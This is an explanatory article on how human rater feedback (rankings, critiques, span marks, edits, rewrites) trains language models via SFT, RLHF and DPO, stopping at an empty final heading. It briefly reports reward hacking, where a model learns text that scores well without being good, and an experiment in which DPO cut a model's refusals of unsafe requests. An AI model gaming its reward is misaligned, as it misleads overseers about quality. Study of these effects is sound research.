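# Should human raters of language models rewrite and edit responses, or only rank them?

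## How human judgements train a language model

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so companies pay raters, often called annotators or labellers in research papers, to judge the models' responses, and then train the models on those judgements. Most often a rater sees two responses to the same message and says which is better. A rater can also explain what is wrong with a response, highlight the faulty parts, correct the text, or write a new response. These tasks all take more effort than choosing the better response. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on what a model can learn from each kind of input, which in turn depends on how the model is trained.

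### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous collection of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error. To generate text, the finished model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, warns that a model can predict tokens well without being helpful, truthful or safe.

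Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test for the third time. What should I do?" Pretraining has fitted the model to the way documents continue, and a document containing those sentences could easily go on with more complaint, or with a question from another learner driver. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, show a real case of this. They asked GPT-3, a pretrained model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story-writing assignments. (They picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, but did not pick among outputs.)

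The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone writes a good answer to the driving-test message, and the model trains to reproduce it token by token. After thousands of such examples, the model answers messages in general, in roughly the same format and style. SFT treats every token of an example as correct, so the model also learns the writer's bad habits, such as waffling.

SFT also needs people who can write good answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says a core reason for training on preferences instead is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

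Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that easier task to train a language model. Raters compare responses, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to predict which response a rater would prefer, giving each response a score. The language model then writes new responses to a large batch of prompts (messages to answer), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters take no part in this last stage, which used about 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT. This training can push a model towards text that scores well without being good, so Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

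Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model. It uses preference pairs, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and adjusts the weights to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. A fixed reference copy of the starting model limits how far the new model can move from it. Türkoğlu points out that the model generates no new responses during DPO, which removes some of the work RLHF involves.

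SFT trains the language model on the exact words of an example response. DPO also uses exact words, but trains the model to favour one version of a response over another. A rater's well-chosen sentence can therefore enter the language model's training data directly in either method. In RLHF, the responses that raters judged train only the reward model. The language model then learns from the reward model's scores on text it has generated itself, so the rater's sentence can influence it only through those scores.

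Current practice mixes these methods. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model trained on, describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients of post-training, the work that follows pretraining. Some of the reinforcement learning needs no rater. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and score the response, and DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rules of this kind. But no program can check whether advice to a dejected learner driver is good. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Those responses need a judge, either a person or another language model, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

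### Five things a rater can do

Take the driving-test message again, and suppose that a model has produced two responses. Response A reads:

> What an incredible journey you're on! Three tests take real courage, and you should be so proud. Get the examiner's marking sheets from all three and look for faults that come up more than once. Book a few lessons on those faults alone, then take a mock test with an instructor who hasn't taught you before. Rebook when you can pass the mock.

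Response B is shorter: "Take more lessons and rebook. You clearly weren't ready."

A rater asked to rank the two responses would probably put A first because its advice is far better. The resulting record contains the prompt, both responses and a label for the winner, perhaps with a degree of preference. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Several raters may contribute to one label. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of rankings from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five people judged each pair independently, and the researchers averaged the three scores that agreed best and rounded to a whole number. The label applies to all of A, including the "incredible journey". It also shows only that A is better than B, so a poor response can win if the other is worse.

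A critique is a written explanation of what is good or bad in a response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, a companion NVIDIA dataset, asked raters for 50 to 250 words on each response, opening with a set phrase about how helpful it was. For Response A, a rater might write:

> The response is mostly helpful. Collecting the marking sheets and looking for repeated faults is specific advice that the user can act on today, and the mock test is a good idea. But the opening congratulates someone who has just described a failure, which seems insincere. I would cut it or replace it with a few words of sympathy.

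In a written critique, the rater describes what is wrong with the response and suggests a fix, but doesn't write a corrected response. Someone or something else has to make the correction before a model can train on the result.

With span marks, the rater highlights parts of a response instead of describing them. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface in which a rater drags the cursor over a passage to turn it green for liked or red for disliked, then ticks reasons from a list. The rater would mark the first two sentences of Response A red and tick "The tone or style doesn't fit what I expect". The rater might mark the sentence about marking sheets green, for directly answering the question. The resulting data are each passage's position, its colour and the reasons. Raters in the study marked an average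 of 4.7 red passages per response and 0.5 green ones, though they were reading long answers based on source documents, which offer more to mark than a few lines about a driving test.

An edit changes the response itself but keeps most of its text. For example, the rater deletes the first two sentences of response A, types "Sorry to hear that. A third fail is frustrating." in their place, and leaves the advice alone. Comparing the two versions shows exactly which words the rater removed and added. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classes this kind of editing as a special case of pairwise comparison, because the corrected response and the original form a ready-made preference pair. The corrected response can also be used on its own as an SFT example. Editors may also note their reasons. In Wang and colleagues' project, one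 group of raters wrote critiques, a separate group edited the responses based on those critiques, and each editor added a summary of the changes.

The last option is a rewrite, a response that the rater composes largely afresh, with or without the model's draft in view. It might read:

> That's a rotten result, but you now have three marking sheets to compare. If the same fault turns up each time, I'd use your next lessons to work only on that. If the faults are all different, nerves may be the problem, and a mock test with an unfamiliar instructor could help more than another ten ordinary lessons.

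The rater has fixed the tone and reorganised the advice around a diagnosis that isn't in A, producing a complete new example answer. This answer and A also form a preference pair, but they differ in tone, structure and content, so the pair doesn't show which difference mattered.

Whether a response needs an edit or a rewrite depends on how much of it is worth keeping. Wang and colleagues did not send editors any response that most raters had found "not helpful", reasoning that it would need a full rewrite. Response B nearly needs one, because it would give the user almost no advice even if an editor softened its second sentence.

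How well a rater writes matters directly only when they edit or rewrite a response, because the model might then learn to imitate their words. Rankings, critiques and span marks leave the response as the model wrote it.

### What InstructGPT's raters did

OpenAI used both ends of this range to train InstructGPT, and later applied the same training method to ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after testing applicants on both writing and ranking. The contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked model outputs for the reward model. The SFT data covered about 13,000 training prompts and the ranking data about 33,000. For each ranking prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs, which yields many comparisons from one round of reading. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

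The written answers were short, typically a sentence or two. The median was 18 tokens on prompts the contractors had made up themselves, which supplied most of the SFT data, and 39 on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The responses that Wang and colleagues' raters edited three years later averaged about 1,640 characters, or several paragraphs. InstructGPT is good evidence that contractors' answers can teach a model to respond to instructions, but it is little evidence of how well contractors write at the length people now expect from an assistant.

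Both kinds of data helped. When contractors compared outputs, they preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and they preferred the model further trained on rankings to the SFT model. They chose the largest InstructGPT model over plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The extra computation was modest. SFT took about 0.13% as much as GPT-3's pretraining, and the reinforcement learning stage took about 1.6%. These figures exclude the cost of the contractors.

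The gain from rankings does not prove that ranking teaches a model more than writing does. Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on the written answers, and the two stages used different amounts of human work. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that comparisons might not be the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggested that raters could edit responses or write critiques instead.

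Even InstructGPT did not rely on rankings alone, so the open question is how much ranking, correcting and writing to buy, and whether the raters who rank, specialists, or a model working from a rater's comments should do the writing. According to Lambert, early post-training relied heavily on carefully written human answers. Now, apart from preference data, companies direct human effort mainly to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do.

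## What a ranking tells the model and what it leaves out

A reward model outputs scores, but a rater who picks Response A over Response B supplies only a choice. To get from choices to scores, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, r, and that a wider gap between two scores makes a rater more likely to choose the higher-scoring response:

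P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

### From a choice to a score

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next token and add one that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. They then adjust the weights to reduce a loss, which for each pair is:

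loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is small when the model scores the winner well above the loser, and large when it scores the loser higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores Response A at 1.0 and Response B at 1.4, perhaps because earlier winners were short. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(−0.4), or 40%. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.91, and training pushes A's score up and B's down. If the scores reach 2.0 and 0.8, the predicted chance rises to 77% and the loss falls to 0.26. The push on the scores is proportional to the predicted chance that the rater would prefer B, so pairs the model already predicts correctly with confidence change it very little.

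DPO uses the same formula but replaces r with a measure of how much more likely the response is under the model being trained than under the fixed reference copy. Both methods therefore start from the same sparse label.

### What the label omits

Because the label applies to the whole of Response A, training can reward its opening along with its advice. A drastically simplified reward model might add up two weights, one for specific advice and one for cheerful congratulation, both starting at zero. A contains both and B contains neither. The label doesn't distinguish between the two, so training raises both weights, say to 0.5. A now scores 1.0, but would score only 0.5 without its first two sentences. Training on one correct judgement has therefore taught the reward model to score the response higher with the opening that the rater disliked.

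A real reward model doesn't have such tidy weights, but the ambiguity is the same, and only other comparisons can resolve it. If raters reject misplaced congratulations often enough elsewhere, the second weight will fall. This doesn't always happen, because if most of the winning responses in a dataset share a polite tone or a lot of detail, the reward model may credit those features even where they are irrelevant, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Raters who like flattery make the problem worse, but that is a fault in their choices rather than in the format. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists some of what the single score has to cover: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste.

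Raters can also record how much better A is. Many projects collect these grades but discard them, because the usual practice is to reduce every judgement to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that this wastes both ties and "slightly better" judgements. NVIDIA's researchers, for instance, included ties when they released *HelpSteer3-Preference* but left them out when training their own reward models. One remedy, which Jiang and colleagues describe in the reward models for Meta's Llama 2-Chat, subtracts a margin from the gap in the formula, so a "much better" pair needs a wider gap than a "slightly better" one. This recovers the strength of the preference but not the reason for it.

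The label is also purely relative. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the formula's probability unchanged, so a comparison doesn't determine what counts as a good score. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert points out that a model can still learn from the order when every response in a comparison is wrong. Researchers can also ask raters whether either response is acceptable. The HelpSteer3-Preference team gave raters the option "Neither response is valid", but then removed every item on which any rater had chosen it, so the reward model was never trained on those judgments.

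Finally, a ranking can't add anything that is missing from all the responses. The rewrite in the driving-test example told the user that scattered faults may point to nerves, an idea that appears in neither A nor B. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that training on a pair with DPO or a similar method changes the relative probability of the two responses, so if both were unlikely, both can stay unlikely. Reinforcement learning is less restricted, because the model keeps producing new responses and a high score can make a rare good one common. But if the model never produces a response that connects scattered faults with nerves, the reward model never gets one to score. Developers can widen the choice by showing raters responses from several models (HelpSteer3-Preference drew on 17), but one of those models still has to produce the good response.

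### Counting the bits

Information theory measures how much an answer narrows down the possibilities. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is more likely. A choice between two responses therefore carries at most one bit. If nine out of ten raters would pick response A, learning a rater's choice gives 0.47 bits on average.

There are 24 ways to order four responses, so a full ranking of four carries up to log2(4!), or about 4.6 bits. The ranking includes six pairwise comparisons, but they carry less than one bit each on average because they overlap. A rater who puts the first response above the second and the second above the third has already put the first above the third. For nine responses, the 36 comparisons carry at most 18.5 bits.

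An edit can carry much more information than a ranking. Response A has 63 words, so an editor who replaces one continuous passage has 2,016 passages to choose from, and that choice carries about 11 bits. The replacement text, "Sorry to hear that. A third fail is frustrating.", has nine words. Even if a reader could narrow each word down to eight equally likely candidates, each word would add 3 bits, bringing the total to about 38.

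Much of that information is useless for training. The editor could have written "That's a shame, especially after three attempts" and the response would have been just as good. If a thousand openings would be equally good, about 10 of the 38 bits only identify which one the editor picked. SFT trains the model on those bits along with the rest. The useful lesson, that this user needs brief sympathy and no congratulation, might take only a few bits to express.

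Reinforcement learning has been very successful even though it gives the model little information per response. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, explains that SFT computes a loss on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gets one score at the end of a response that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a popular training library, puts the information gained at roughly 1 bit per attempt. The blog post reports a common argument that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already present in the pretrained model. If that is right, a few bits may be enough to select a tone the model can already produce, but not to teach it a fact or an idea it lacks.

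### Why rankings are useful anyway

Rankings are quick to collect, and a reward model extends them to responses that no rater has read. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports an early example from machine translation. The researchers had university students judge 800 German-to-English translations from TED talks, and used the judgements to improve a translation system. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human-written reference from 0 to 100.

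The translation system initially scored 27.0. Training it directly on the 800 rated translations raised the score to 27.5. When the researchers first trained a reward model and used it to score new translations, the system reached 27.8 with pairwise choices and 28.1 with ratings from 1 to 5. In addition to the 800 judgements, they trained the reward model on 90,000 automatically scored translations from other material. Training the system on human-written references could add about 7 points, but required about 153,000 of them.

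Raters can also rank the model's current responses. According to Lambert, developers generally assume that preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. Models write differently, and a reward model needs to be reliable on the kind of text it will score. He adds that the evidence for this assumption is not well documented, though Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. New rankings reflect the model's output as it improves, which is the basis for the claim that ranking lets a model write better than its raters. Edits do too, if editors work on the model's latest responses. An answer written from scratch may not address the model's current mistakes, because its writer doesn't need to know what they are.

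### Rankings and edits as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to describe rankings and edits in the same terms. They were writing about robots, but the idea carries over to text. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, C, in which the person tends to pick whatever leads to better behaviour. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, specifies the behaviour that each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses option c is then:

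P(c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) ÷ the sum of e^(β·r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the highest reward. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick that option.

When a rater ranks two responses, the options are A and B, and each stands for itself. With β set to 1, the formula becomes e^(r(A)) ÷ (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))), which is another way to write the Bradley–Terry model.

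The formula can treat an edit in two ways. In what Jeon and colleagues call an improvement, the only options are the original and the edited version, so the edit becomes a ranking with the edited version first. In a correction, the options include every change the person could have made. The editor who cut the congratulation and kept the advice could have cut only the first sentence, or some of the advice, or nothing, and the edit is evidence against all of those options. Treating the edit as a correction therefore yields much more information.

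The extra evidence depends on guessing correctly which options the editor considered, since nobody gives the editor a list of possible edits. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. Perhaps the editor left the advice alone because the instructions asked for minimal changes, or because they had never taken a driving test and couldn't improve it. A training method based on the assumption that they had considered every alternative would treat the advice as close to perfect. For a rewrite, that assumption is even stronger, because the options are all the responses anyone could write and the rater may have thought of only two. In a ranking of A and B, the options are known because the rater has both on the screen.

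A choice from a short list of options can also reveal more about what a person wants than a choice from a long one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives an example in which a person demonstrating a task has many options, most of them equally good under either of two theories of what the person wants. A comparison can offer just the two options on which the theories disagree most.

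Jeon and colleagues also tested a program that chose which kind of feedback to request next. In the environments they tried, demonstrations worked best early, when the program's estimate of the reward was still rough, and comparisons were better later for refining it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in the same order.

### A controlled comparison

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of feedback directly, but on simulated control tasks instead of text. In the ten tasks, a program learned to make a virtual body walk or swim, to push an object with a robot arm, or to drive in traffic. Each task had a known reward, so the researchers could generate the feedback by computer, 10,000 items of each kind. Besides comparisons, they simulated ratings, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between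 those groups. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained a new program on that model's scores. For corrections, they used the same loss as for comparisons and treated the corrected behaviour as the winner.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds based on groups of situations generally did best, though demonstrations beat them in a swimming task. Combining all six reward models was less dependable, matching the best single model in one running task but doing no better than average in a walking task.

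This undermines the assumption that comparisons are the best format, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to pay people to edit text. The simulated corrections came from expert programs, and the researchers kept only those that scored higher than the original behaviour. Human editors sometimes make a text worse, and 10,000 corrections would take them far longer than 10,000 choices. Metz and colleagues left language models and real human feedback to future work. *MAVRL* (2026) has since reported better results from training one model on several kinds of feedback together, again on standard reinforcement learning tasks.

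### How reliably people rank

All of this assumes that raters' choices are stable. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency, since the better response wins only with a certain probability, but it assumes that all raters have the same preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among several assumptions that often fail in practice. Another is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C.

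People don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 of their earlier comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" judgements to test their models. Lambert also mentions prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response disproportionately influences the choice, and Response A begins with its worst lines. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark up both responses before choosing between them, which may encourage a more careful reading.

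Different people agree about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts and daily life, which would include advice about a driving test. If all the disagreement came from independent, equally frequent errors, each expert would be right about 83% of the time, and a label would carry about a third of a bit of information. Some of the disagreement is surely due to taste, which a reward model's single score can't represent.

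The researchers call 71.4% a practical upper limit for any model trained on those labels. That seems too low, because a model that learns from many raters can average out some of their individual errors. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, yet a language model matched the majority view on 72% of pairs.

Published agreement figures also depend on which judgements the researchers counted. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with larger disagreements penalised more. The team calculated this after removing outlying judgements and the items on which raters disagreed most. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 0.52 on Fleiss' κ, a related measure, for three raters comparing dementia-care conversations.

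Before chat assistants existed, Kreutzer and colleagues compared pairwise choices between translations with ratings from 1 to 5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between students was 0.24 for choices and 0.23 for ratings. When the students judged some items twice, their self-consistency was 0.51 for choices and 0.40 for ratings, but with groups of only 14 and 16 the difference was not statistically significant. The students found choosing slightly easier than rating, though it was hard when two translations were similar or equally bad. With ratings, the researchers could correct for harsh and generous raters, which raised agreement to 0.28, but they had no such correction for choices.

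Berger and colleagues cite Kreutzer and colleagues' study as evidence that pairwise choices are less reliable than ratings, although Kreutzer and colleagues called the two comparable. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely when choosing between pairs than when giving scores. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another's 3.65.

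Berger and colleagues have a better argument for edits. A rater who ranks two existing responses has to form a preference between them, which can be difficult when they are close. An editor starts with one response and writes another that is meant to be better, so the preference exists before the second response does. This avoids close calls, but it guarantees only that the editor thinks the new version is better.

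## How an edited response becomes a training signal

When an editor corrects a response, developers can record the prompt, the model's original response and the edited version. They can train the model to imitate the edited version or to assign it a higher probability than the original. They can also train a second model to make similar edits. The choice of method affects what the model learns from the edit.

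### Imitating the edited version

The simplest method is SFT, which discards the original and treats the edited version as an example answer. The loss adds up one term for every token:

SFT loss = −Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is the i-th token of the edited response, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6.

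In the driving-test example, the editor replaced the first two sentences of Response A and left the advice alone. The result has 55 words, 46 of them the model's own. The model probably already gave those 46 words quite high probabilities, so most of them add little to the loss, and the model has most to learn from the editor's nine.

The congratulation the editor deleted doesn't appear in the training example, so SFT can discourage it only indirectly. The probabilities of all possible first words add up to one, so making "Sorry" more likely must make some other first words less likely, but SFT doesn't target "What an incredible journey" in particular. SFT also reinforces any poor sentences the editor didn't have time to improve. And if the editor adds a fact that the model had no way of knowing, SFT trains the model to state it anyway.

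### Preferring the edit to the original

Keeping the original gives developers a preference pair, with the edit as the winner. They can train a reward model on this pair with the same loss they use for rankings. The simplified reward model from the previous section scored Response A at 1.0 and would score the edited version, which lacks the congratulation, at 0.5, so it predicts a 38% chance that a rater would prefer the edit. Training on the pair lowers the weight on congratulation but doesn't change the weight on advice, because both responses contain the advice and it cancels out of the difference between their scores.

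DPO applies the same idea directly to the language model. With y⁺ for the edited response and y⁻ for the original, the loss is:

DPO loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

The reference model, π_ref, is the fixed copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the edited response becomes more likely relative to the original.

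The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so any text before the first change cancels out of the DPO loss. Suppose a second editor takes the corrected driving-test answer and changes only its ending, from "Rebook when you can pass the mock" to "Rebook once you've passed two mocks in a row". The two versions share their first 49 words, up to and including "Rebook". Each of those words follows the same text in both versions, so it contributes the same term to both halves of the loss, and subtraction removes it. DPO then compares "once you've passed two mocks in a row" with "when you can pass the mock" as continuations of the same 49 words. The shared words don't affect the training update either, because the update is also a difference between two terms, one for each response (*Gradient-Gated DPO*, 2026).

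Unchanged text that comes after the first change doesn't cancel completely. The first editor changed the opening, so the same 46 words of advice follow sympathy in one version and congratulation in the other. DPO raises the probability of the advice after "A third fail is frustrating" and lowers it after "you should be so proud". These two effects act on the same weights and largely oppose each other, but they leave a net change that the editor didn't intend.

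### Llama 3's three-way order

Meta combined ranking and editing to train Llama 3, according to the model's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For each prompt, raters compared responses from two different models and recorded their preference on a four-level scale, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then encouraged raters to improve the preferred response by editing it or telling the model what to change. As a result, some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

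An edited response ranked above the chosen one shows that the rater still wanted something changed, whereas a ranking alone can't show whether the chosen response was any good. Comparing the edited and chosen responses also shows what the rater wanted changed, which is harder to tell from the chosen and rejected responses because they may differ in every sentence.

Meta trained a reward model on these orders. It then used the latest language model to generate 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt, and the reward model to select the best one for SFT. An edit could therefore influence the language model through the reward model's scores, even if the edited response was never used as an SFT example. Meta's account of the editing step includes no comparison with training on rankings alone. It is evidence that Meta found edits worth collecting in 2024, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

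### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss falls when the edited response becomes more likely relative to the original, even if both become less likely. For example, the edit might start with a log-probability of −60 and the original with −40, which is plausible because the model wrote the original. Suppose training then lowers the edit to −65 and the original to −60. The original has fallen by 20 and the edit by only 5, so with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to produce the edit.

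*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It can be harmless, since the lost probability may go to equally good responses, but the researchers also found cases where it went to responses with the opposite meaning. In their simplest experiment, models used a single token to answer whether they agreed with a statement. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

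This happens because of how a model chooses its next token. The model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and a token becomes more likely as the model's internal state lines up with that token's vector. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. When "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction removes the large part that the two vectors share and leaves mostly what distinguishes them. The vector for "Yes" may point further in that remaining direction than the vector for "No" does.

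Razin and colleagues found the same effect in a more realistic test. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses and labelling refusals as better than non-refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training reduced the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Edits seem especially prone to this problem, because an edited response resembles the original by design. Several studies attribute displacement to similarity between the paired responses, though *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that they measure similarity differently. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes it to similarity of meaning, and reports that displacement also affects examples the model didn't train on. Earlier work had suggested that displacement was more likely when the responses differed by only a few characters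 or words (a small edit distance), but edit distance did not predict displacement when Razin and colleagues tested this on two standard preference datasets.

A measure based on the model's internal vectors predicted how far the probability of preferred responses fell during training. It adds up the vectors over each response in a pair, takes the inner product of the two totals, and subtracts the preferred total's inner product with itself. Higher scores went with larger falls. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, which suggests that edits consisting mainly of deletions may need particular care. But neither dataset was made up of edits, so the result doesn't show that near-identical pairs are safe.

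### Changing the loss

Developers can drop the riskiest pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and the model refused more unsafe requests after training instead of fewer. Discarding 95% of the data is much easier to accept when a model generated it than when people spent hours editing it.

Another remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which increases if the preferred response becomes less likely. Meta did this for Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2. It also left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this was why some models repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly.

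The SFT term also prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. However, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that DPO with an SFT term scored only about half as high as plain DPO on a general preference dataset.

A more thorough change is to specify what should happen to each response separately. In 2025, D’Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, proposed a family of losses called APO. Write r(y) for β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is positive if a response has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. Two of the losses are:

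APO-zero loss = σ(r(y⁻)) − σ(r(y⁺))

APO-down loss = σ(r(y⁺)) − σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

APO-zero raises the probability of the edited response and lowers that of the original. Each response has its own term in the loss, so a fall in the edited response's probability adds to the loss, though a larger fall in the original's can still outweigh it. APO-down lowers both probabilities, and the original's further. This makes sense when the model already writes better than the edited response. If a model usually produces work worth 9 out of 10, training it to imitate an edited response worth 8 will make it worse, even if the original was worth 6. The choice between the two losses therefore depends on whether the editor's finished text is better than what the model typically writes.

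D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested these losses by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on revisions by GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model. For each of 32,000 prompts, Llama wrote a response and GPT-4-turbo revised it, changing as little as possible. In a second dataset, GPT-4-turbo answered each prompt without seeing Llama's response, and the researchers labelled its answer as the better of the two. Comparing the two datasets is close to a direct comparison between editing and rewriting, though by a model rather than human raters.

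On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, the revisions raised Llama's score by up to 7.65 points with APO-zero but only 0.55 with plain DPO. The fresh answers lowered it by 1.70 points with APO-zero and 5.00 with DPO. They helped most with SFT alone, raising the score by 2.45 points. According to the researchers, a fresh answer differs from the original in many ways unrelated to quality, and a model trained on pairs learns from all of those differences.

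These figures are the best of 18 checkpoints from each training run. The order was different on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a model judge, where SFT on the fresh answers gained 6.99 points and training on the revisions with APO-zero gained 5.08. The revisions differed from the originals by about 1,100 characters on average, almost as much as two responses that Llama wrote independently (about 1,260). The experiment therefore supports pairing a revision with its original, but provides little evidence about a nine-word correction.

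### Why imitation should come first

Berger and colleagues studied human edits of machine translations. Each example in their data contained an English sentence, a machine translation and a corrected version, with 7,000 examples for German and 9,290 for Russian. They trained Tower-Base, an open multilingual model, using SFT on the corrected translations, IPO, or a loss that added SFT to IPO. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. They also tried IPO and the combined loss on a model that had already been through SFT.

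SFT followed by preference training worked best. On XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality, the untrained model scored 94.8 for German, SFT raised this to 97.0, and SFT followed by the combined loss reached 97.6. For Russian, the untrained model scored only 65.1, because it often translated its instructions instead of the sentence. Preference training alone, using IPO, raised this to just 72.9. A model that can't yet do a task gets little help from learning that one good translation is slightly better than another. SFT reached 93.6, and SFT followed by the combined loss reached 94.8, slightly above the human corrections, which scored 93.8.

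SFT raised the probability of both the corrected translations and the faulty machine translations, even though it had never trained on the faulty ones. In Russian, the faulty translations gained more. The two versions are so alike that making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. In German, IPO alone lowered the probability of both versions, but it lowered the faulty version's more. When SFT came first, it made the corrections more likely, and preference training then held down the probability of the faulty versions.

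Berger and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the corrected translation a higher average probability per token than the faulty one. On the German test data, this rose from 58% before training to 62% after SFT, 68% after IPO and 70% after SFT followed by IPO. The researchers suggest that IPO's fixed gap may suit some pairs better than others. If two translations share a long opening, the few words that differ must account for the whole gap.

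### Learning from small improvements

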